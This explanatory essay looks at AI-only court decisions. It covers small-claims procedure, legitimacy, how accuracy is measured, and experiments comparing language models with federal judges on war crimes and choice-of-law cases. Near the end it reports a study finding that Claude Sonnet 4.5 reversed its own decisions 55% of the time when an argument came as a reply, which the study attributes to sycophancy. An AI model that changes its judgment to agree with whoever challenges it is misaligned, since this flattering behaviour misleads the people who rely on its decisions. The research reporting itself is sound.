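# Deciding Legal Cases with AI and No Human Judge: Accuracy, Legitimacy and Appeals

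## How courts decide and review cases, and what removing the judge would change

In court, a judge hears both sides of a dispute and issues a decision that the state will enforce. Courts in many countries now give their judges AI systems, mostly large language models (programs that read and write ordinary text), for jobs such as summarising documents and drafting. A court or tribunal could go further and use AI-only decisions in some cases, meaning that an AI system makes the binding first decision and no human approves it before it takes effect. An AI-drafted decision, by contrast, has no force until a judge or arbitrator signs it. AI-only decisions also differ from rule-based automation, in which software applies fixed, hand-written rules to data. For example, a program can add interest to an unpaid invoice without having to read an argument.

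The appeal of deciding cases without a human judge is mostly that it would save time. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts. It also describes judges who spend hours on files that run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few features, and who then write almost identical judgments. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil and presumably handles such files herself. Some of this work seems a poor use of a judge's time, and following a judge through a small case helps show which parts.

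### One claim, from filing to appeal

Ubergizmo's *AI And Human Lawyers Team Up To Win Debt Dispute* (June 2026) reports that an HR consultant won a dispute over £7,000 in an English court with the help of Garfield AI, an AI platform that prepared the papers. According to Andersen (2026), in *AI-tjänst bakom historisk domstolstvist*, a barrister argued the case because AI may not yet do so in court. Ordinary legal help might have cost more than the debt.

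In an invented claim of the same size, a consultant runs a training course for a small company and bills it £7,000. The company refuses to pay because it thinks half the sessions were useless. The contract requires the company to make any complaint in writing within fourteen days. The company's manager says she phoned on day ten and emailed on day twelve. The consultant remembers the call but denies receiving any email.

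The consultant files a claim form and pays a fee. The company has fourteen days to answer, or twenty-eight if it first acknowledges the claim. If it doesn't respond, the consultant can ask for a default judgment, which court staff enter for the full sum without checking whether the sessions were any good. The company can later ask a judge to set that judgment aside, usually by showing a real prospect of defending the claim. Bailiffs enforce a default judgment just as they enforce a contested one, but it establishes only that one side didn't answer. Counting default and contested judgments together therefore overstates how much judging a machine could take over, since a default judgment involves hardly any.

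If the company does answer, the court sends both sides to a free telephone mediation. If that fails, a district judge hears the case, probably for an hour or two. The judge has five jobs.

1. Finding the facts. Did the manager send the email? The judge looks at her sent folder, listens to both people and decides what is more likely than not.
2. Choosing the rule. The contract has its clause about written complaints. English law also requires the consultant to do the work with reasonable care and skill. The judge has to decide how the two fit together, and whether the clause is one that a court will enforce.
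3. Applying the rule. A phone call isn't writing, but perhaps the consultant said "leave it with me". And if the sessions were poor, how much should come off the bill?
4. Giving reasons. A few minutes of speech will usually do in a small claim. The loser must be able to tell why they lost, and an appeal judge must be able to check it.
5. Taking responsibility. The order is the judge's own act, and the judge answers for it.

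Choosing and applying a rule mostly involve working with text, which language models do well. Finding facts is harder to hand over to a model when the answer depends on who is telling the truth. For this reason, Herbert Dixon, a retired judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, expects AI judging to begin with brief, document-based proceedings, according to ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*. That seems sensible, although it can be hard to tell which cases can be decided on documents alone. The consultant's claim looks like one of them until the email is considered.

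A language model can write fluent reasons for either result, so the text alone is weak evidence of how the model reached its decision. Judges can also write reasons for either result, up to a point. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira asks whether the duty to give reasons sets a structural limit on AI in judging, beyond which the decision is no longer the same kind of legal act.

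If the judge were removed, it is not obvious who would be responsible for the decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the guidance for judges in England and Wales, states that judges are personally responsible for all material that goes out in their name. Albania's courts do not use AI yet, but its reply in the CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by a council of European judges, likewise states that if a judge blindly followed a flawed AI suggestion, the error would be the judge's.

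A judge can be responsible for a decision without having to pay damages for it. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) reported a US ruling that judicial immunity, which shields judges from lawsuits over their decisions, covers an order for which a judge had allegedly relied entirely on AI. Judges can still face discipline. In Spain, a judge drafted a judgment with ChatGPT and forgot to delete his own questions from it. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* describes a proposal to suspend him for fifteen days and fine him €501, which prosecutors opposed because they saw no disciplinary offence. If AI decided a case alone, there would be no judge to discipline. A court could make an official or a supplier answerable for the system as a whole, but that person would never have considered the consultant's claim.

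In England, a party who loses before a district judge has twenty-one days to ask for permission to appeal. A circuit judge then considers whether the decision was wrong, or unjust because of a serious procedural irregularity. The circuit judge works from the papers and rarely overturns a finding about who told the truth, because the district judge saw the witnesses. Appeals from England's First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as benefits and tax, are narrower because a party can generally go to the Upper Tribunal only on a point of law.

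In a fresh hearing, or trial de novo, a court hears the whole case again and gives no weight to the first decision. California offers one, before a different judge, to defendants who lose in small claims court, but not to claimants who lose their own claims.

The type of review a court offers matters much more when no human made the first decision. Appeal judges defer on the facts because a judge or jury watched the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply if an AI system concluded from documents that a company's manager never sent an email, yet an appeal limited to legal error would leave the finding in place. A fresh hearing would give the company a human fact-finder, but the court would have to hold the full hearing it had hoped to avoid.

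### Four ways to bring in an AI system

A court could use AI in the consultant's claim under any of four arrangements.

1. AI assists. The system transcribes, searches or summarises, and the judge decides. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, notes that English judges have had Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025. That September a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm using it in a reported decision, to summarise the parties' documents. Other judges write their judgment in the normal way and then take the software's suggestions for anonymising it, as New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) explains.
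2. AI drafts and a human signs. In Kazakhstan software prepares rulings in routine, uncontested matters, and judges review and sign them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026) puts this at up to a quarter of a judge's workload.
3. AI decides, with human review on request. The system's decision binds both sides unless one of them asks for a human.
4. AI decides finally. No human looks at the case at any stage.

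What follows mainly concerns an arrangement in which AI decides cases and a human reviews them on request. In February 2020, Villu Kõve, Chief Justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, suggested that AI might handle some standard matters in which the law leaves no discretion from beginning to end, with people involved only in disputes or appeals. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) quotes his remark.

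Human review on request is very different from requiring a judge to sign an AI draft. A required signature takes a judge's time in every case, while review on request takes it only when somebody asks. All the time saved therefore comes from cases where nobody asks, and errors in those cases go uncorrected. "On request" is also vague, since it could mean an appeal on a point of law or a fresh hearing, which would give the company that lost very different chances to challenge the decision.

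A judge's signature on an AI-drafted decision protects the parties only if the judge reads the draft. Sargeant found that policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, and that no evaluation of a UK deployment had examined whether the oversight works. When a judge signs a draft without reading it, the result is close to a decision made by AI alone.

### Where things stand in December 2026

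No recent country survey reports a court that lets a language model decide contested cases alone. The broadest, the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, lists 176 court tools, most of them European. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 support decisions, often by helping with research and drafting, and the commission knew of no fully automated decision-making without human supervision. Courts outside Europe use AI in much the same way. Brazil's Supreme Court has an assistant that summarises documents and drafts reports, and courts in Buenos Aires use ChatGPT in employment cases, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. Chinese courts have software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, as Ferrari and colleagues describe. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente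 judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that judges in California are testing an assistant and that litigants won't know whether it is reviewing their case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, commits England and Wales to AI that supports judicial decision-making and does not replace it. The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a similar principle in February, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026). Estonia's "robot judge" is a semi-automated procedure for small debts. Abu Dhabi does issue some orders with no human involved, but The Law Reporters' *ADID Expands AI Integration to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services* (2026) gives examples like cancelling a travel ban once someone has paid a fine, where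 there is little left to contest. CEPEJ's survey covers 2025 and mainly Europe, while the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's covers criminal proceedings and official sources, with only occasional civil cases. A small civil court could therefore have gone further without appearing in either, though probably none has.

### Reasons to accept a decision

Legitimacy is the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision they dislike. The company that has to pay £7,000 may have a low opinion of the judge and still have reason to pay, because a court with lawful authority heard its side and explained the result. Whether the company actually pays can be measured, but that is a separate question from legitimacy.

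Perceived fairness is how fair people say a procedure or decision is, usually on a rating scale. These ratings can't establish whether an AI-only decision would be legitimate, because people can rate a lawful court as unfair or a fraudulent one as fair. Low ratings would still be a practical problem for any court that tried AI-only decisions, and Dixon considers public acceptance the biggest obstacle at the moment.

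There is little evidence from real cases. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose legal matters went through an AI-assisted process anywhere in the UK justice system. Evaluators had mostly asked the staff who use the tools, and had relied on their own estimates of the time saved.

### Correct by whose standard

Accuracy can mean agreement with the law, with what human judges do, or with a later reviewer, and a single decision can score differently on each.

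Suppose that, in the consultant's claim, the clause about written complaints is valid and the manager never sent the email. An AI system awards the consultant the full £7,000 because the company did not complain in writing, which is correct under the law. But if ten district judges are given the same file and seven of them take £2,000 off the bill, because the consultant knew from the phone call that the client was unhappy, then the AI system's decision is wrong when measured against human judges. An appeal judge then reads the decision, finds no explanation of why the AI system rejected the manager's evidence about the email, and sends the case back to start again without saying who should win.

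Each standard is flawed. Measuring agreement with the law assumes that the law has one answer, but good lawyers disagree about the answer in many contested cases. Sargeant warns that legal data rarely contain "ground truth", and that systematic bias against a group can be difficult to tell from valid legal reasoning. Measuring agreement with human judges treats whatever judges do as correct, even when they act out of mercy or prejudice. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in the ABA Journal that judges weigh social, moral and political considerations. An AI system that ignored all of these could score lower on agreement with judges because it followed the rule.

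Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, prefers a contest in which respected evaluators compare AI and human decisions on the same facts without knowing which is which. He expects that many people would switch to an AI system that routinely did at least as well as the humans, because it would be so much cheaper. Blind review is probably the best test available, though its results depend heavily on who the evaluators are and what they reward.

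Once a court has picked a standard, the error rate is the share of all first decisions that are wrong by that standard. Measuring it means re-examining a random sample of cases, including those that nobody appealed. The appeal rate and the overturn rate are easier to collect. The appeal rate is the share of first decisions that a party challenges, and the overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes. Neither can replace the error rate, because appealed cases are not a random sample. People appeal when they have money, advice or a strong sense of grievance.

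The share of court decisions upheld doesn't show how many were correct, because a wrong decision that nobody challenges stays in force just as a right one does. The head of Kazakhstan's Supreme Court told the president that 98.9% of local court decisions had been "upheld as legal and justified", and gave AI part of the credit, according to Orda.kz's *Supreme Court Chair Meets with President Toqayev*. Another Kazakh tool suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice repeats a report that its use led to a 20% fall in prosecutors' appeals against sentences between 2020 and 2024. The sentences may have improved, but prosecutors may also have stopped contesting any sentence that matched the software's suggestion.

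## Two experiments that gave AI models the same cases as federal judges

The Kazakh figures can't show whether the sentences were right, because nobody had an independent answer to compare them with. Researchers can create one by writing a case themselves and settling in advance which outcome the law supports. They then give the same file to many people and count how many reach that outcome. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), by a Chicago law professor and an independent researcher, gave a language model a war crimes appeal that other scholars had already put to US federal judges. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did the same with a newer model and a car accident case. In both experiments the model decided without human approval, but its decisions were not binding.

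Both experiments bear on an old argument about how judges decide cases. Formalism is deciding by legal rules and precedent alone. Realists hold that judges also respond to justice, policy and sympathy, and many realists think judges are often right to do so. A formalist and a realist can therefore disagree about whether a decision contains a mistake.

### The war crimes appeal

The first case comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić was chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff and supported the Bosnian Serb army, which committed crimes against Muslim civilians. The trial chamber convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting those crimes. In 2013 the appeals chamber overturned the conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The central legal question in the experiment is whether the law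 requires specific direction.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 federal judges to affirm or reverse the conviction in a lightly altered version of the case. They varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a 2014 decision of the tribunal holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which favours affirming. The other half received a 2004 decision holding that it is necessary, which favours reversing. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

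The two precedents and two defendants make four versions of the case (a 2 × 2 design), and each judge saw one. If the precedent matters, judges who received the 2014 decision should affirm more often than those who received the 2004 one, whoever the defendant was. If sympathy matters, Vuković should lose more often than Horvat, whatever the precedent. The most revealing version pairs Horvat with the 2014 precedent, which favors affirming, because a formalist would uphold his conviction and a realist might be tempted to overturn it.

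Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, put the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools. Posner and Saran then gave it to GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, 25 times in each version. The trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o to take in at once, so they had the model summarise it and the precedent first. The differences they report between the three groups imply these rates:

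| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges who affirmed | Students who affirmed | GPT-4o runs that affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges treated the two defendants very differently. Spamann and Klöhn originally reported a gap of 45 percentage points, but it is about 37 in the corrected data that Posner and Saran used. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges. If anything, they affirmed more often when it favoured reversing. Law professors in a survey had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

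The students did what the professors expected of the judges. Switching the precedent lowered their affirmance rate by about 31 percentage points, and switching the defendant made almost no difference. For GPT-4o, switching the precedent lowered the rate by 22 points, and switching the defendant changed it by six points, which could easily be chance.

On this basis Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist. It was formalist compared with the judges, but the label is somewhat generous. When the precedent favoured reversing, GPT-4o still affirmed 76% of the time, while a model that simply followed the precedent would never have affirmed. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts affirm most decisions and the model learned from text about them. Such a bias would be a serious flaw in a system that hears appeals. It is less relevant to a system that makes first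 decisions, because that system has no earlier ruling to affirm.

Each group also wrote short explanations. No judge mentioned sympathy, so a party reading the reasons would not have known that the defendant's character mattered. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, and never discussed policy. The students discussed policy in 63% of theirs, so their arguments resembled GPT-4o's much less than their results did. Three judges wrote reasons for affirming but then recorded a vote to reverse. GPT-4o never made that mistake, but the judges had only an hour for the whole exercise.

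Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld Horvat's conviction every time, now arguing that the existing law was good policy. It could describe realism well enough, however. They gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 article about trapped explorers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges take different views of the law, and asked how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal. GPT-4o predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would abstain.

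GPT-4o treated the two defendants differently under only one instruction, which was to play a legal scholar assessing the trial court. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards judging as humans do, but by their own description the model was more likely to accept the sympathetic man's conviction, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

They also reran the case with six other models. Including reruns with changed settings, 12 of the 14 were closer to the students than to the judges, and the two exceptions both came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full file without summaries, differed from the judges by about 60 points on average and from the students by 33. A model that followed the precedent every time would show gaps of about 58 and 35 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time. Half of the reruns with the full file showed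 some effect of sympathy, though in one of them the effect went in the wrong direction. The summaries may have removed the details that made Horvat likeable. If so, sympathy for him had no effect on GPT-4o partly because its memory was too small for the full file.

### The car accident

Critics of the first experiment pointed out that few judges ever see a war crimes appeal. The second experiment used a much more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages for a car crash. Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-5, this time in full, and ran the model 200 times.

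Beatrice Parker is badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska has no limit. The crash happened in one of these states and both friends lived in the other. Rodgers has since moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, which explains why a court there has the case. The two states choose between competing laws in different ways:

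- Wyoming has a rule. Its courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened.
- South Dakota has a standard, meaning a more open-ended test. Its courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties.

Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the friends was more sympathetic. A sympathetic character might be a paramedic, for example, and an unsympathetic one a drug dealer. Each factor had two options, which made eight versions of the case.

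In one version, the case is in South Dakota, the crash happened in Nebraska, both friends lived in Kansas and Parker is the sympathetic one. South Dakota's courts consider where the injury happened, where the careless driving happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The first two factors point to Nebraska and the last two to Kansas. The file includes a comment from the Restatement, a summary of American law that South Dakota's courts follow on this question. It says that if both parties live in the same state, that state's law is likely to govern damages. The file also includes two decisions in which the South Dakota Supreme Court applied the law of the parties' shared home state. In one, a passenger fell from a bus in Missouri, but the court applied South Dakota law because the passenger and the bus company both came from South Dakota.

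Kansas law therefore applies, and Parker gets $250,000. Rodgers's later move doesn't change this, because the choice of law depends on where the two lived when they crashed. GPT-5 chose Kansas law in all 25 runs of this version, compared with two of the 11 judges who were given it.

If Parker's case were in Wyoming, Nebraska law would apply because the crash happened in Nebraska, and she would get the full $750,000. All four judges who were given that version agreed. The table below shows the results for all eight versions. GPT-5 chose the law in the fifth column in every run of every version.

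| Court | Crash in | Both lived in | More sympathetic | Law counted as correct | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | 4 of 12 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
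| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |

The judges followed the law 52% of the time and GPT-5 followed it 100%. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 of 48), but Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered to the judges or that rules restrained them more than standards. In their summary for a law blog, which Lutzi (2023) published as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they wrote that the judges were less predictable than expected, even under seemingly clear rules.

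Posner and Saran judged GPT-5's written reasons to be clear and accurate in every run. They also checked whether the experiment had been in GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 couldn't name the study the materials came from, and several times it confidently credited them to Cass Sunstein, another law professor. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can learn an answer without being able to identify its source.

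Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and the other models that Posner and Saran tested did less well:

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Posner and Saran attribute the two lowest scores to older models that don't reason, meaning they don't work through intermediate steps before answering. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because GPT-4o doesn't reason either and is older than GPT-4.1, yet it scored 90%. Posner and Saran also class Llama 4 Scout as a reasoning model in one paper and as a non-reasoning model in the other.

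GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the state where the friends lived in every run, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A court that used it in Wyoming would have decided every case of this kind wrongly. Judges who are right half the time make different mistakes from one another, and a lawyer who sees two of them disagree has a reason to look more closely. Lawyers have no such disagreement to alert them when a model always makes the same mistake.

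### Why so few judges applied the cap

If every judge had followed the law, 46% would have applied Kansas's cap, but only 31% did. In a draft of *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021), Klerman and Spamann called it unexpected that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice. The file describes Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and under a cap the worst-hurt victims lose the most. Wanting to do justice differs from sympathy for one party, because a judge may think that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation.

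The South Dakota decisions fit this idea fairly well. Judges there chose Nebraska law, and so avoided the cap, in 17 of 23 cases when the crash happened in Nebraska and in 16 of 25 when it happened in Kansas. They seem to have preferred Nebraska law wherever the crash happened. In Wyoming, where the rule gives judges less discretion, two judges still avoided the cap by openly relying on a public policy exception.

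Other parts of the data fit that explanation badly. Judges applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases where the law required it and in 10 of the 33 where it didn't. The judges in those 10 cases denied Parker $500,000 that the law, as Posner and Saran read it, gave her, which is hard to see as doing justice. Posner and Saran also say the numbers are too small to establish that judges are averse to caps.

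Many of the judges also just made a mistake. In South Dakota, 26 judges chose the law that the researchers counted as wrong, and 14 of them wrote that the two friends lived in different states. They went by where Rodgers lived at the time of the case, but what matters legally is where he lived at the time of the crash. Five of the 14 ended up applying the cap, so they probably weren't trying to avoid it, though perhaps some of the others were.

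GPT-4o got the same point wrong. All 21 of its errors came in South Dakota cases where the law called for the cap, and 12 involved the wrong date. In seven cases, it gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law, which no judge in the same position did. GPT-5 made neither mistake.

### Whether a perfect score makes a better judge

GPT-5 probably applied the law more reliably than the human judges in this case, but the size of the gap depends on some choices in the experiment. The case also tests only part of what judges do, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 is a better judge overall.

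The human samples are small. In the war crimes appeal, the 40% of judges who upheld Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured it were four out of ten. In the car accident case, only two judges received one of the versions. The 52% figure also depends on how many judges received each version, and 48 of the 61 had the harder South Dakota standard. Giving the eight versions equal weight raises the judges' score to 61%. Without that adjustment, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 40% to 65%. None of this closes the gap with GPT-5. The judges' neglect of precedent in the war crimes case also seems unlikely to be due only to the small sample of 31, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports that precedent had barely any detectable effect on 299 judges from seven countries in a similar appeal.

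Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs of GPT-5 are closer to asking one person the same question repeatedly than to asking 200 judges. This is less of a problem for a court that adopted GPT-5, because it would also be using one model in case after case and would want to know how consistent it was. GPT-4o was less consistent. When Posner and Saran later repeated its 100 war crimes runs, 24 of the outcomes changed. The bigger limitation is that all the GPT-5 runs concern a single dispute. Which friend is more sympathetic has no bearing on the law, so GPT-5 answered only four legal questions, fifty times each. Getting all four right deserves credit, but it isn't enough to justify making GPT-5 a judge.

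The "correct" answers are also open to dispute. In the war crimes appeal the precedent was persuasive, meaning a judge may follow it but doesn't have to. Spamann and Klöhn themselves called it weak. The tribunal had also gone back and forth on specific direction, so a judge could reasonably have rejected either precedent. Even the defendant's remorse might matter a little, if a judge took it as a clue to what he had intended at the time.

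South Dakota's standard raises the same problem. Klerman and Spamann treat it as having become a rule that the law of the parties' home state applies. Posner and Saran aren't convinced, because under the Restatement the home state is only *likely* to be the right one. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and Parker's medical treatment were all in Kansas. The opinion gets a fact about Rodgers wrong, but a lawyer could seriously make the same argument.

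One way to allow for this is to count only the plain mistakes. Fourteen judges in South Dakota chose the wrong law and used the wrong date for where the friends lived. In Wyoming three judges departed from the rule, but two of them relied on the public policy exception. If that exception was open to them, only one Wyoming judge made a plain mistake. That makes 15 of 61 judges, or roughly a quarter, while GPT-5's error rate would still be zero. The count is rough because some judges may have reached the right result for bad reasons, but a quarter is still a high error rate for a routine legal question.

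The judges also worked in unnatural conditions. They had no clerks, no colleagues to consult and less than an hour, and they knew that nobody would pay or go to prison because of their decisions. Judges deciding real cases would presumably catch some of these mistakes, but we don't know how many.

Finally, in both experiments somebody else had already established the facts. In the car accident case, an earlier judge had settled who was driving, who lived where and how much Parker's injuries were worth. In the war crimes appeal, both sides had agreed a statement of facts. GPT-5 had to choose a rule, apply it and give reasons. In the consultant's £7,000 claim, it would also have had to decide whether the manager sent her email, and neither experiment tests that kind of fact-finding. The results support AI-only decisions most strongly where the parties agree about what happened and disagree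 only about the law, which is fairly unusual in small claims.

### Following the rule or doing justice

A legal realist would worry about GPT-5's perfect score. Rules produce bad results in cases nobody foresaw, and on this view judges keep the law tolerable by bending it when they have to. Posner and Saran say that a model's formalism might endanger the rule of law. The damages cap supports their concern. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's struck down the state's cap in 2019, a year or two after the judges in the experiment had been reluctant to apply it. GPT-5 applied the cap because the case file presented it as the law. If such a model made every first decision, courts might take longer to notice that a law had become unacceptable.

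A formalist can answer that the Kansas Supreme Court acted openly, giving a constitutional reason that everyone could read and argue with. A trial judge who dislikes caps and quietly finds that Nebraska has the closer relationship never writes down that motive, so the losing side can't challenge it. The judges who went easier on Horvat didn't mention his remorse either. Formalists also worry about who benefits when judges bend rules, which in the war crimes case was the defendant who made the better impression.

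Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model that predicted this better than the judges did, and estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because they also weighed the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the law had deliberately left out. A formalist would say that the judges were jailing people against the law, while a realist might say that they were protecting public confidence in a statute that had left out something important. The model only made predictions, and a judge still had to grant or refuse bail. Few legal questions depend on a single measurable quantity, as this one did.

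In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o can't be the better judge because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks that students are better judges than professionals. This seems too quick. Students lack experience with witnesses, settlements and the consequences of court orders, but they can still read a precedent correctly. To fault GPT-4o for agreeing with the students, Posner and Saran need to explain why the students were wrong about the precedent. A stronger reason for caution is that the experiments have no independent measure of a just result. They can show that GPT-5 follows rules more closely than judges do, but not whether it should, which depends on what judges are for.

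In practice, the researchers suggest only that AI could decide certain low-stakes disputes where a rule applies mechanically and people broadly agree that it should, subject to review by human judges. That is close to AI-only decisions with human review on request, and the car accident case shows how the overturn rate in such a system could be misleading. When South Dakota's standard pointed to Kansas law, GPT-5 capped Parker's damages every time, but 17 of 23 judges did not. If Parker could get a fresh hearing before a judge like these, she would have roughly a three in four chance of winning another $500,000. If she won, the court's overturn rate would count GPT-5's decision as a failure, even though it was right by the researchers' standard.

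## Whether AI decisions stay the same when wording, model or advocate changes

GPT-5 followed the law in every run of the car accident case, but the two legal memoranda in each version of the file did not change between runs. Real parties hire different lawyers, or none, and describe similar facts in different words. If those differences change the result, two people with the same claim can get different outcomes, although courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. A party might also win only because it could afford the better advocate.

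### When one side argues better

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocate affects a model's decision. They argue that a judge must be open to persuasion, or there is little point in hearing both sides, but a judge who always sides with the better speaker isn't really deciding the case.

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking for someone's opinion before and after an argument. That doesn't suit a court, where the judge is supposed to hear both sides before forming a view. Suttle and Lillis instead had the same advocates argue many cases, on sides drawn at random. Each advocate gets the better side about half the time, so if the quality of argument makes no difference, each should win about half the time. For any two advocates, persuadability is the gap between their wins, $m_1$ and $m_2$, divided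 by twice the number of trials, $n$:

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

The cases were 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the Irish Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the US federal courts of appeals. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases over 24,000 trials. Many of these set-ups used the same model with more or less reasoning. Some models were commercial, and others were open ones that a court could run on its own computers.

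Every set-up was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two sides in the opposite order. Some of their results:

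| Model deciding | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Winner changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano was probably close to guessing, even though it looks like the most independent judge in the table. Reversing the order changed its decision more often than a coin toss would have. In another test, each model decided a case without any arguments and then saw an argument for the other side only. GPT-5 nano switched 82% of the time, GPT-5.1 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. So the larger models seem to have judged the cases for themselves, while GPT-5 nano couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. DeepSeek switched 76% of the time, which would be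 worrying in small claims, where one side often writes nothing useful.

In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision 11% of the time when it only read the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency of models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A court that let the losing party challenge a decision before the same model that made it might therefore see many reversals that had little to do with the merits.

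A judge can be right to be swayed by a better advocate, who may raise a legal point that the judge would have missed. To test whether legal content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself, giving one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content mattered at least a little. They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the models consistently did. The models may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are not a reliable standard for assessing the models.

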